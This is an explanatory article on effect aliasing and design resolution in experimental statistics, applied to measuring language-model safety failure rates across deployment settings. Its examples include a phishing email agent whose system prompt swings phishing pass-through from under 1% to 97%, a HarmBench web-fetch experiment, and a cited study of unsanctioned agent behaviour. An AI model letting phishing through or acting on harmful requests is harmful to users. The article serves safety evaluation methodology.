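# Effect aliasing and design resolution when language model safety failures depend on factor interactions

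## Main effects and interactions among deployment settings

Effect aliasing is a problem in the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which tests to run when several things can vary. An experimenter who cannot test every combination of settings tests a selected part of them. The results then show some effects only as a sum or a difference, so the experimenter can't tell how much each contributed. Statisticians call such effects aliased, and they grade how serious the aliasing is by the design's resolution. These methods come from farm trials and factories, but they matter for language models because a model's safety can depend on how it is set up, and there are far more possible setups than anyone can test.

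### One model, many configurations

The operator, the company or person who deploys a model, writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user message) and decides which tools the model may call, such as a browser or a mailbox. The operator may also add retrieval, which fetches documents into the model's input, or memory that persists between tasks. The same model therefore appears in many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, including chat applications, browsers and enterprise workflow builders, and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only four of the 30 came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

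In experimental design, each setting that the experimenter varies is called a factor, and each of its values is a level. The simplest designs give every factor two levels, coded -1 (low) and +1 (high). This coding is natural for a setting like memory, which is either off or on, but arbitrary for two wordings of a prompt, where "high" means the wording whose effect the experimenter wants to know. A configuration, or run, assigns one level to every factor. The experimenter samples many responses at each configuration, and the failure rate is the share that count as unsafe.

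With k two-level factors there are 2^k configurations, so seven factors give 128 and twenty give 1,048,576. Published evaluations already vary enough factors for this growth to be a problem. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 features of a model's environment affect unsanctioned behaviour. Twelve factors at two levels each would give 4,096 configurations.

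Even small sets of configurations can have gaps. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose memory accumulates misleading entries, tests models with a standard system prompt, with safety guidelines added, and with both the guidelines and a memory-correcting tool. It runs each version with and without simulated users who reward risky shortcuts. The guidelines, the tool and user feedback are three two-level factors, so there are eight possible configurations, but the benchmark covers only six. It omits the two that have the tool without the guidelines, so the results show the tool's effect only when the guidelines are already in place.

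An evaluator with money left over can spend it on testing more configurations or on collecting more responses at the configurations already chosen, with different benefits. The online textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* derives the variance of an estimated effect in a full two-level design with k factors as 4σ²/(m·2^k), where m is the number of independent responses at each configuration and σ² is the variance of a single response, which is p(1-p) for a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p. Doubling m therefore halves the variance of the estimate.

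Repeated sampling at one configuration can be worthwhile, although it doesn't measure the failure rate at any other configuration. In *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*, Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli (2026) had language models combine cause-and-effect diagrams, varying the elements of the prompt and repeating every combination five times. Depending on the procedure, the models' own randomness accounted for up to 96% of the variation in results, and it could dominate even at temperature zero, the setting researchers choose to make outputs repeatable. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise enough.

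### A phishing agent with two settings

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested language models as email agents that decide, without human involvement, whether to proceed with a link or block it. The main benchmark crossed two factors, with 11 models and 10 prompt strategies, and used 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails with one strategy and 97% with another.

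Litvak attributes that whole swing to the wording of the system prompt, but the benchmark can't support this because the strategies also differed in the user prompt, the text that accompanies each email. For example, the strategy whose system prompt told the agent to value efficiency also asked for efficient handling in the user prompt. Litvak acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the main experiment mixes the effects of the two prompts, and ran another experiment, on two Gemini models, to separate those effects. It tested all four combinations of a neutral or security-oriented system prompt with a neutral or security-framed user prompt. Litvak reports recall, the share of phishing emails that the agent blocked, so the failure rate is 100% minus recall.

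| System prompt | User prompt | Gemini 3 Flash: recall | failure rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash: recall | failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral (-1) | neutral (-1) | 52.8% | 47.2% | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| neutral (-1) | security (+1) | 67.4% | 32.6% | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| security (+1) | neutral (-1) | 98.5% | 1.5% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| security (+1) | security (+1) | 85.7% | 14.3% | 93.1% | 6.9% |

The calculations below use recall to match the published figures. Using failure rate instead would reverse the sign of every effect but leave its size unchanged.

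The main effect of a factor is the mean response at its high level minus the mean at its low level, averaged over the other factors:

ME(A) = ȳ(A+) - ȳ(A-)

On Gemini 3 Flash, the main effect of the system prompt is (98.5 + 85.7)/2 - (52.8 + 67.4)/2 = 92.1 - 60.1 = +32.0 percentage points. The main effect of the user prompt is (67.4 + 85.7)/2 - (52.8 + 98.5)/2 = +0.9 points.

The effect of security framing in the user prompt depends on the system prompt. With the neutral system prompt, this framing raised recall from 52.8% to 67.4%, a gain of 14.6 points. With the security-oriented system prompt, it lowered recall from 98.5% to 85.7%, a loss of 12.8 points. The main effect of +0.9 points is the average of these two changes. An operator uses one system prompt or the other, and so would see either the gain or the loss, not the average.

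Statisticians call those two figures simple effects, because each is the effect of one factor with the other held at a fixed level. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) lists the choice between main effects and simple effects among the decisions an investigator should make before picking a design. Safety work very often calls for a simple effect, since the operator wants to know what a change will do to a particular agent. A main effect is an average over agents that weights the levels of the other factors equally, whether or not those levels are equally common in real deployments.

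The two-way interaction measures how far the simple effects disagree. It is half the difference between one factor's effect at the high and at the low level of the other:

INT(A,B) = ½ [ME(A | B+) - ME(A | B-)]

For Gemini 3 Flash, this gives ½(-12.8 - 14.6) = -13.7 points. The system prompt's effect is +45.7 points with a neutral user prompt and +18.3 with a security-framed one, which gives the same result, ½(18.3 - 45.7) = -13.7.

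Litvak reports -27.4 for this interaction, which is the full difference without halving. Both figures are correct, but halving makes the interaction comparable to a main effect. As NIST's *How do you select and scale the process variables?* explains, an interaction's column in the coded table is the product of its two factors' columns. Here the product is +1 in the first and last rows and -1 in the middle two. Mean recall is 69.25% in the +1 rows and 82.95% in the -1 rows, a difference of -13.7 percentage points. Like a main effect, the halved interaction compares the mean of one half of the runs with the mean of the other half, and it has the same standard error if the responses are equally variable throughout.

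The full difference comes out naturally when the experimenter codes the levels as 0 and 1. Writing s for the system prompt and u for the user prompt, the four results for Gemini 3 Flash are then

recall = 52.8 + 45.7s + 14.6u - 27.4su

and each coefficient measures a departure from the neutral baseline. Rocke (2026), in a lecture also titled *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, points out that this coding makes conditional changes easy to read off, but recommends -1 and +1 for most purposes. A regression on the -1/+1 codes brings in yet another factor of two, because each coefficient is half the corresponding effect:

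recall = 76.1 + 16.0s + 0.45u - 6.85su

Papers can report the same interaction as -27.4, -13.7 or -6.85, so a reader comparing them has to check which convention each one uses.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern less sharply. The main effects are +37.4 for the system prompt and +10.6 for the user prompt. The user prompt effect is the average of a gain of 26.0 at one system prompt setting and a loss of 4.7 at the other. The published interaction is -30.7, the difference between those two effects, or -15.35 under the convention that halves the difference.

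Part of this is surely a ceiling effect. An agent that already blocks 98% of phishing emails has little room to improve, so the second security instruction was bound to add less than the first. But a ceiling effect can't explain why the second instruction made things worse on both models. How much confidence these losses deserve depends on the number of emails behind each percentage, which Litvak does not give for this experiment. With 100 phishing emails per configuration, treated as independent samples, the standard error would be about 3.7 points for the 12.8-point loss and about 2.9 for the 4.7-point loss, so only the larger loss would stand out from sampling noise. With 1,000 emails, as in the main benchmark, both would.

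The four rates also leave out the legitimate emails that the agent blocked by mistake. There could be many of these, since the security-first strategy blocked an average of 57% of legitimate mail across the models in the main benchmark.

### One factor at a time

The obvious economy is to start from a baseline, change one setting, put it back, and change the next. This is one-factor-at-a-time testing, and as Flandre and colleagues note it covers only k + 1 of the 2^k configurations. In the phishing experiment it would have covered the first three rows of the table. A tester would have seen that the user prompt adds 14.6 points to the neutral baseline and the system prompt adds 45.7, and with nothing else to go on would have predicted the agent with both:

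52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1%

Adding the two separate effects to the baseline predicts a recall of 123.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 113.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both are impossible because recall cannot exceed 100%. A tester who capped the figure at 100% would expect the agent to miss nothing, but on Gemini 3 Flash it missed one phishing email in seven. The 113.1% prediction is 27.4 points too high. This error equals the full difference of differences, because only the missing fourth run could have revealed the interaction. Testing a million emails at each of the other three configurations would have made the prediction more precise without correcting the error.

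Adding up separate effects can also underestimate the combined effect. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested two changes to a bearing, one to its heat treatment and one to the shape of its outer ring. The baseline bearing had a relative life of 18. One change alone raised it to 21 and the other to 23, so adding the separate gains predicts 26 for the pair, but the bearing with both changes lasted 106. If these numbers were failure rates, the pattern would be more worrying than the phishing one, because each setting would look nearly harmless when tested alone.

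One-factor-at-a-time testing can properly measure what a single change does to a known baseline, but even for that it uses its data poorly. It estimates each effect from two configurations, and the responses at all the others contribute nothing to that estimate. *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments* (Telford, 2007) describes factorial designs, which vary the factors together so that every response counts towards every effect. Suppose we test seven factors with N responses in total, all with the same variance σ². A one-factor-at-a-time test divides the responses equally among eight configurations and estimates each effect with variance 16σ²/N. A full factorial design divides them equally among all 128 configurations and estimates each main effect with variance 4σ²/N. One-factor-at-a-time testing would therefore need four times as many responses for the same precision.

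Testing every configuration quickly becomes impractical as settings are added. At 1,000 responses per configuration, seven settings give 128 configurations and require 128,000 responses, which a well-funded evaluator might manage, but twenty settings require more than a billion. Beyond a handful of settings, any design has to leave out most configurations, and the tester must decide which to keep. With seven settings, a tester can choose eight of the 128 configurations so that every response still contributes to the estimate of every main effect, but each estimate then combines the main effect with interactions like the one that made the phishing agent's second security instruction counterproductive.

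## Aliasing: how a partial set of configurations merges effects

Three settings, A, B and C, are enough to show how leaving out configurations merges effects. Suppose a tester runs only four of their eight configurations. Daniel's *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research* credits the statistician D. J. Finney with introducing partial experiments of this kind, in a 1945 paper that also brought the word "alias" into statistics. Finney's *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) explains that in such an experiment every main effect and every interaction has at least one alias, and the results cannot show which of them produced an observed difference. Finney thought this made fractions of little use with fewer than five factors. The three-factor case is therefore more a teaching example than a recommended design, but the same merging happens when a tester studies seven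 settings in eight runs.

### Generators and defining relations

One way to choose the four runs is to write down every combination of A and B, then set C in each run to the product of their codes.

| Run | A | B | C = AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

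The rule C = AB is the design's generator. Multiply both sides by C and it becomes C² = ABC. Any column multiplied by itself is a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I, so the rule now reads

I = ABC

This is the defining relation, and ABC is its only word. It means the product of the three codes is +1 in every run, as the last column of the table shows. A fraction defined by rules of this kind is called regular.

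Multiplying both sides of the defining relation by an effect gives that effect's alias. For A, this gives A = A²BC = BC. Similarly, B = AC and C = AB. The equals sign means that the two columns of codes are identical in these four runs, although the effects may be very different in size.

The four configurations the tester left out also form a regular fraction. In all of them ABC is -1, so the generator is C = -AB, the defining relation is I = -ABC, and the alias of A is -BC.

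Smaller fractions need more generators. To fit five factors into eight runs, a tester could write out all combinations of A, B and C and add D = AB and E = AC. These rules give the words ABD and ACE, but if two products are constant then so is the product of the two, which here is BCDE. The full defining relation is I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, and multiplying it through by A gives the alias chain

A = BD = CE = ABCDE

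The estimate of A therefore contains four effects added together. The third word is easy to forget, and without it an analyst would miss that the BC and DE interactions share an estimate.

Woods and Lewis (2015) explain in *Design of Experiments for Screening* that q generators produce 2^q - 1 words, so every effect has that many aliases. Seven factors in eight runs need four generators, so each estimate combines 16 effects. Daniel works through one such design, in which the aliases of every main effect include three two-way interactions. A design's resolution is the length of its shortest word, which determines how bad the merging is.

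### Why the estimate of A contains BC

Let a, b and c stand for the codes of the three factors in a given run. The expected response in that run is

y = μ + ½(aA + bB + cC + abAB + acAC + bcBC + abcABC)

where μ is the mean over all eight configurations and the capital letters stand for the sizes of the effects. As before, each coefficient is half the corresponding effect.

The tester estimates A by averaging runs 2 and 4, where A is high, and subtracting the average of runs 1 and 3, where it is low. In runs 2 and 4, the codes for B, C, AB and AC are each -1 once and +1 once, so those terms cancel. The codes for A, BC and ABC are +1 both times, and the average is

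μ + ½(A + BC + ABC)

In runs 1 and 3 the same four terms cancel again. This time the codes for A and BC are -1 in both runs while ABC stays at +1, which gives

μ + ½(-A - BC + ABC)

Subtracting the second average from the first leaves A + BC. In the half with I = -ABC, the same steps give A - BC.

In the four runs of the table, A is high exactly when B and C are at the same level. Suppose A is a browser tool, B is retrieval and C is memory. The browser is then on when retrieval and memory are both on or both off, and off otherwise. If the agent fails more often in the runs with the browser, the browser may be the cause, or the agent may do badly when retrieval and memory match. A tester would calculate the browser's effect and the interaction of retrieval and memory by adding and subtracting the same four numbers in the same way.

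How much aliasing distorts an estimate depends on the size of the aliased effect. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, split a four-factor experiment into halves with I = 1234 and I = -1234, where the numbers stand for factors. The estimate for factor 1 is 5.4 in one half and 5.8 in the other. Its alias, the interaction of factors 2, 3 and 4, is only -0.2, so either half would have been adequate. A tester who runs only one half can't make this comparison and has to rely on outside knowledge that the alias is small.

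### The alias matrix

Multiplying words only works for regular fractions. A more general formula covers any set of runs. Put the columns for the terms that the tester intends to estimate into a matrix X₁, and the columns for the terms the tester leaves out into X₂. The responses are then

y = X₁β₁ + X₂β₂ + noise

where β₁ and β₂ hold the true coefficients. Least squares with X₁ alone gives the estimate (X₁'X₁)⁻¹X₁'y. Substituting the expression for y and averaging over the noise gives the expected value of the estimate:

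β₁ + (X₁'X₁)⁻¹X₁'X₂β₂

The matrix (X₁'X₁)⁻¹X₁'X₂ is the alias matrix. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) uses it in this form to describe the bias that two-way interactions cause in estimates of main effects. For the four runs with I = ABC it is

| Estimate | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for A shows that the estimate of A contains all of the BC interaction and none of the others. Woods and Lewis note that the entries are always 0, 1 or -1 for a regular fraction, but can take fractional values for other designs.

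One-factor-at-a-time testing also has an alias matrix. With three factors, the expected value of its estimate of A is A - AB - AC + ABC. This is the correct simple effect of A at the baseline, but as an estimate of the main effect it is aliased with three interactions, compared with one in the regular fraction.

The alias matrix doesn't depend on the responses, so a tester can compute it before sampling and choose runs that give a better one. But the bias is the alias matrix multiplied by β₂, and the size of β₂ depends on the model under test. Woods and Lewis likewise distinguish the pattern of bias, which the design controls, from its size, which the experimenter cannot control.

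### Noise and confounding

More responses at the same configurations reduce noise but do not change the aliasing. Repeating every run r times multiplies both X₁'X₁ and X₁'X₂ by r, and the two factors cancel, so the alias matrix stays the same. The estimate becomes more precise, but it is still an estimate of A + BC.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model, using 16 of the 32 combinations and training each twice with different random seeds. The defining relation was I = GMSEH, with one letter for each change. The interaction GM, between an attention gate and a different optimiser, was +0.0108 with one seed and +0.0124 with the other, in units of the model's prediction error. This agreement makes noise an unlikely explanation, but GM is aliased with the three-way interaction SEH, and the seeds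 would agree just as well if SEH were responsible. Sengupta states that replication cannot separate the two, and adds that a contrast near zero could hide two large effects with opposite signs.

Aliasing is different from confounding in observational data, although Daniel and also Box and Hunter say "confounded" where others say "aliased". In logs from live deployments, operators who switch on a browser tool may also serve different users, so a higher failure rate among their agents could come from the users. Randomly assigning the tool would remove this bias, and adjusting for the type of user would reduce it. Neither would help with aliasing, which comes from the choice of configurations. A tester can list every alias in advance, which nobody can do for confounders.

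*Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta, 2024) shows that the two problems can occur together. In August 1989 Austria raised unemployment benefits for people whose previous jobs had paid little. Low earnings and a date after the change together fully determined who received the increase, so its effect was aliased with the interaction of earnings and time. Ordinary confounders, by contrast, make a treatment more or less likely without fully determining it. Researchers who impose a fractional design on observational data face both problems. According to *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019), they need groups with similar background characteristics before they can analyse the data like an experiment, and the aliases remain afterwards.

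Observational studies with aliasing are often very large. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta remark that few experimenters would replicate a four-run half of a three-factor design when they could run all eight configurations, whereas a policy can place thousands of people in each of a few groups. Language model evaluations could fall into the same pattern, since responses are easy to sample and a configuration may take real work to set up. C would remain aliased with AB even if the number of responses varied between configurations.

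### Harmful requests and a retrieval tool

To see what a half fraction does to real model behaviour, we need an experiment that ran every configuration. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, ran one on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. Each request gave the model a web address and asked it to use the page for something harmful, and the researchers recorded whether the model called a tool to fetch the page. They could separate 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a modifier that made the request more specific (such as "step by step"). GPT-4o wrote seven other versions of each of these requests by swapping the topic or the operation for neutral wording, deleting the modifier, or combining these changes.

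These factors are parts of what a user writes, not settings that an operator controls. The response is not a failure rate, because a model that fetches a page for a neutral request has done nothing wrong. Even for the original requests, the harm is in the answer rather than the call, since the tool only reads pages. Granite-3.1-8B, an open-weight IBM model, gave a harmful answer after 68.7% of its calls across all 296 harmful requests that the researchers drew from HarmBench.

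Nawal and colleagues warn that the rewriting changed how natural and actionable the requests were, as well as their meaning. A second model that audited the split accepted all three parts in only 86 of the 134 requests it judged. The average main effects across the seven open-weight models barely changed when the researchers kept only those 86. These problems don't affect the arithmetic of aliasing, which is what the data are used for here.

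The table gives the percentage of requests on which Granite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called the tool. A code of +1 means the original wording is present, and -1 means the wording is neutral or missing.

| Topic (A) | Operation (B) | Specificity (C) | ABC | Granite-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | 75.5 | 89.0 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
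| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 27.2 | 46.9 |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | 72.8 | 89.7 |

With all eight configurations, the main effect of the topic on Granite is

(97.3 + 27.2 + 70.1 + 95.9)/4 - (75.5 + 95.9 + 98.0 + 72.8)/4 = -12.9 points

The same calculation gives -35.4 for the operation and -12.3 for specificity. For the interactions, the AB, AC or BC product determines which four rates go on each side. The AB interaction is -12.6, AC is -9.9, BC is -10.5, and the three-way interaction ABC is -10.2. Nawal and colleagues define the AB interaction without the factor of one half, so their formula would give -25.2. They also subtract in the opposite order for main effects, so their published figure for the operation is +35.4.

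Now suppose that a tester had run only the first four rows, where ABC is +1. The estimate for the topic would be

(97.3 + 27.2)/2 - (75.5 + 95.9)/2 = -23.5 points

and this is A + BC, or -12.9 - 10.5, apart from rounding. A tester who ran the last four rows instead would get (70.1 + 95.9)/2 - (98.0 + 72.8)/2 = -2.4, which is A - BC. The other main effects go the same way.

| Effect on Granite's call rate (points) | All eight runs | Half with I = ABC | Half with I = -ABC |
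|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (A) | -12.9 | -23.5 | -2.4 |
| Operation (B) | -35.4 | -45.3 | -25.5 |
| Specificity (C) | -12.3 | -24.9 | +0.3 |

With the I = ABC half, the tester would conclude that all three parts of a request matter a good deal, and would overstate the effects of topic and specificity by a factor of about two. A tester who used the I = -ABC half to choose factors for further study would conclude that only the operation matters and drop the other two. The specificity estimate of +0.3 in that half (-12.3 minus -12.6) is the kind of cancellation that Sengupta warns about.

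Sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement. The two topic estimates are 21 points apart, while every estimate from a half would have a standard error of about 2.8 points if the 147 requests behind each rate were independent samples. With a hundred times as many requests, the standard error would shrink to about 0.3 points, and a tester with the I = ABC half would still get an estimate close to -23.5 and be much more confident in it.

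Most of the disagreement comes from one configuration, the original request. Granite called the tool on 27.2% of the original requests and on at least 70.1% of every other version, so its call rate drops mainly when all three parts are present. The original request is in the I = ABC half, where it lowers all three estimates, and is missing from the other half. A tester who ran only the I = -ABC half and added up its main effects would predict a call rate of 70.4% for the original request, which is plausible but 43 points too high. The estimates from the I = ABC half predict a rate of 120.8% for the fully neutral request, which is impossible, so a tester could notice that error.

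The two designs differ only by a minus sign in the generator, and in principle both merge effects to the same degree. But a tester who knows that one configuration matters most, such as the one about to go into production, can choose the sign so that the tested half includes it.

One-factor-at-a-time testing would not have avoided the problem. A tester who started from the fully neutral request and restored one part at a time would see the call rate change by -0.7 points for the topic, -22.5 for the operation and -2.1 for specificity. A tester who started from the original and neutralised one part at a time would see the call rate rise by 43 to 69 points, whichever part they neutralised. Both sets of figures are correct simple effects, but the topic seems to matter very little in the first and a great deal in the second.

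The same half fractions would have distorted the estimates much less for Mistral-Nemo-12B, another model in the experiment. It called the tool on at least 95.9% of requests in every configuration, so its interactions were small. Its estimated topic effect is -0.7 in one half and -1.0 in the other, compared with -0.9 from all eight runs. The alias matrix is the same as for Granite, and a tester with only four runs on each model could not tell directly which model's estimates to trust.

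For GPT-4.1, the merging changes the sign of an effect. With all eight runs, the main effects are -14.2 for the topic, -22.8 for the operation and -8.0 for specificity. Specificity shares an estimate with the interaction of topic and operation, which is larger, at -12.8. The I = ABC half therefore gives -20.8 for specificity, most of which comes from the interaction. The I = -ABC half gives +4.9, suggesting that more specific harmful requests make the model slightly more willing to fetch the page. On the same assumption of independent samples, that is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a tester applying the usual 5% threshold would report it as a real effect in the wrong direction. Running the other four configurations would reveal the error by letting the tester separate the main effect from the interaction.

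## Design resolution III, IV and V

The four-run half fraction with I = ABC aliases main effects with two-way interactions because its only word has three letters, and multiplying it by a main effect cancels one letter and leaves two. A longer word aliases main effects with interactions of more factors, which are usually less of a concern. Box and Hunter therefore graded designs by resolution. In a design of resolution R, no effect of p factors is aliased with any other effect of fewer than R - p factors. For a regular fraction, R is the length of the shortest word.

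The two definitions agree because each letter of an effect can cancel at most one letter of a word. Multiplying an effect of p letters by a word of R letters therefore leaves at least R - p letters.

| Resolution | Example | A main effect can share its estimate with | A two-way interaction can share its estimate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | I = ABC | two-way interactions and higher | main effects, other two-way interactions and higher |
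| IV | I = ABCD | three-way interactions and higher | other two-way interactions and higher |
| V | I = ABCDE | four-way interactions and higher | three-way interactions and higher |

A design's resolution describes its worst aliasing. Even at resolution III, a factor that appears in no three-letter word has a main effect that is not aliased with any two-way interaction. At resolution IV, main effects can still be aliased with three-way interactions, which can be large. Granite's three-way interaction in the web-fetching experiment was -10.2 points, nearly as large as the main effect of the topic. If a fourth factor had been set by D = ABC, an interaction of that size would have been added to the estimate of D's main effect.

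In a design of resolution R, any R - 1 factors also appear in all their combinations. Box and Hunter point out that 32 runs can do this for any three factors out of sixteen, which helps a tester who expects two or three settings to matter but doesn't know which. Counting letters gives the resolution only for regular fractions. *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs* (Beder and Diestelkamp, 2015) discusses how statisticians have extended resolution to designs with partial aliasing.

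### How many runs each resolution needs

The table gives the fewest runs with which a regular two-level design reaches at least each resolution, based on NIST's *Tabulated Designs*.

| Factors | III | IV | V | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

Resolution can sometimes be raised without adding runs. Four factors in eight runs can have resolution IV, so there is no reason to accept III, and five factors in 16 runs can have resolution V. Going from IV to V with seven factors takes many more runs. Every regular 32-run fraction of seven factors has a word of four letters or fewer, so the tester has to use 64 runs, even though there are only 29 quantities to estimate (the mean, seven main effects and 21 two-way interactions).

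These are numbers of configurations, and using more configurations does not necessarily require more responses in total. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, the manual for a program that constructs designs, recommends resolution V where resources allow and IV otherwise. It warns that resolution III designs "offer no protection against interactions".

Designs of equal resolution can merge different numbers of two-way interactions. Chen, Sun and Wu (1993), in *A Catalogue of Two-Level and Three-Level Fractional Factorial Designs with Small Runs*, compare two resolution IV designs for seven factors in 32 runs. One has a single four-letter word and merges three pairs of two-way interactions, while the other has two such words and merges six pairs. In 1980, Fries and Hunter proposed minimum aberration as a criterion for choosing between designs of equal resolution. The experimenter prefers the design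 with fewer words of the shortest length and, if the counts are equal, compares each next length until they differ. A design that no other beats has minimum aberration. According to *Minimum aberration and model robustness for two-level fractional factorial designs* (1999), such designs avoid merging two-way interactions with main effects as far as possible and tend to divide the rest evenly among the merged groups.

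Both criteria treat all effects with the same number of factors as equally important, which is sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with three factors that an engineer controls and three "noise" factors, which vary in use but can be fixed during a test. The engineer mainly wants to know how the controlled factors behave as the noise changes. If interactions of three or more factors are negligible, a 16-run design of resolution III lets the engineer estimate the three controlled main effects and six of the nine interactions between a controlled factor and a noise factor. The resolution IV alternative lets the engineer estimate all six main effects but none of those interactions. Similarly, the operator of a deployed language model chooses the system prompt and the tools but not what users write or how long their conversations last. An operator who wants a prompt that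 works whatever users do might reasonably choose the design with the lower resolution.

### Seven settings in eight runs

Take an invented agent with seven settings, each absent (-1) or present (+1):

- A: a persona in the system prompt
- B: a safety instruction
- C: tools that can act, for example by sending mail
- D: retrieval
- E: memory
- F: a confirmation step before the agent acts
- G: a long prior conversation

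The tester writes out all eight combinations of A, B and C and sets the other four factors by D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. Box and Hunter use the same generators for their seven-factor example. The defining relation has 15 words. The shortest seven have three letters, so the design has resolution III.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
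| 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | 6% |
| 2 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 6% |
| 3 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | 2% |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 2% |
| 5 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | 6% |
| 6 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | 22% |
| 7 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | 2% |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 18% |

Leaving out interactions of three or more factors, the seven estimates contain the following effects.

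| Setting | What its estimate contains |
|---|---|
| Persona | A + BD + CE + FG |
| Safety instruction | B + AD + CF + EG |
| Tools | C + AE + BF + DG |
| Retrieval | D + AB + CG + EF |
| Memory | E + AC + BG + DF |
| Confirmation step | F + AG + BC + DE |
| Long conversation | G + AF + BE + CD |

Each of the 21 two-way interactions appears exactly once. Assigning different letters to the settings would change which main effect an interaction is aliased with, but every interaction would still be aliased with one.

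The failure rates follow a simple rule. The agent fails on 6% of requests, the safety instruction takes off 4 points, and a persona together with tools adds 16. The other four settings do nothing. The true main effects are therefore -4 points for the safety instruction and +8 each for the persona and the tools, and the interaction of persona and tools (AC) is also +8. From the eight runs, the tester's estimate for memory is

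(6 + 2 + 22 + 18)/4 - (6 + 2 + 6 + 2)/4 = 12 - 4 = +8 points

Memory has no effect on failures, but it appears to raise the failure rate exactly as much as the persona or the tools. The persona and the tools are present together only in runs 6 and 8, and memory is on in both, so the tester never sees that the agent would have failed just as often without it.

An operator who believed the estimate might turn memory off in the agent of run 6 and expect the failure rate to fall from 22% to 14%, but it would stay at 22%. One hint of the mistake is that the estimates add up to an impossible failure rate of -2% for an agent with none of the seven settings. With a higher baseline rate, that prediction would not be negative, and the hint would be missing.

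More runs would separate these effects. In a 16-run design of resolution IV, memory no longer shares its estimate with any two-way interaction, but persona × tools still shares its estimate with BG (safety instruction × long conversation) and DF (retrieval × confirmation step). The better of the two 32-run designs that Chen and colleagues compare keeps 15 of the 21 two-way interactions clear of main effects and other two-way interactions. The tester can assign factors to letters so that persona × tools is one of the 15. A 64-run design can keep all 21 clear.

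The tester could also study fewer settings in the same eight runs, but the resolution then depends on which columns remain. Keeping A, B, C and G leaves only the word ABCG, which gives resolution IV. Keeping A, B, C and D leaves only ABD, which gives resolution III.

### Two recent studies of language models

Sengupta used a resolution V design to study five changes to a small language model. Its 16 configurations give separate estimates of the mean, the five main effects and the ten two-way interactions. Adding expert layers that process only some of the input had the largest main effect, reducing the model's prediction error by 0.098. The two-way estimates were much smaller, at most 0.012 in size, although six of the ten exceeded Sengupta's margin for noise.

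One extra run suggests that the higher-order interactions aliased with these estimates were not negligible. Sengupta separately trained the model with none of the five changes, which is outside the fraction, and found that adding the attention gate to it reduced the error by 0.019. The main effects and two-way interactions from the fraction predict an increase of about 0.001. The gap of 0.02 is about four times the standard deviation that Sengupta's noise estimate implies for such a comparison. The gap could come from one higher-order interaction or from several small ones, and one extra run isn't enough to identify which.

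With the repeats, the study used 32 runs, enough to train every possible combination once. Doing so would have estimated every effect with the same standard error and no aliasing. But Sengupta would have lost the direct measurement of noise from repeated runs, which was valuable because an indirect estimate based on the spread of the effects had been about six times too high.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a resolution IV design to test four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The aids were retrieval (R), a stop hook that sends invalid files back for repair when the agent tries to finish (S), a validator that the agent can call while working (X), and a memory sheet of useful terms (M). A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the files matched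 a reference. The researchers ran eight of the 16 combinations, those with an even number of aids, three times each on 17 validation tasks.

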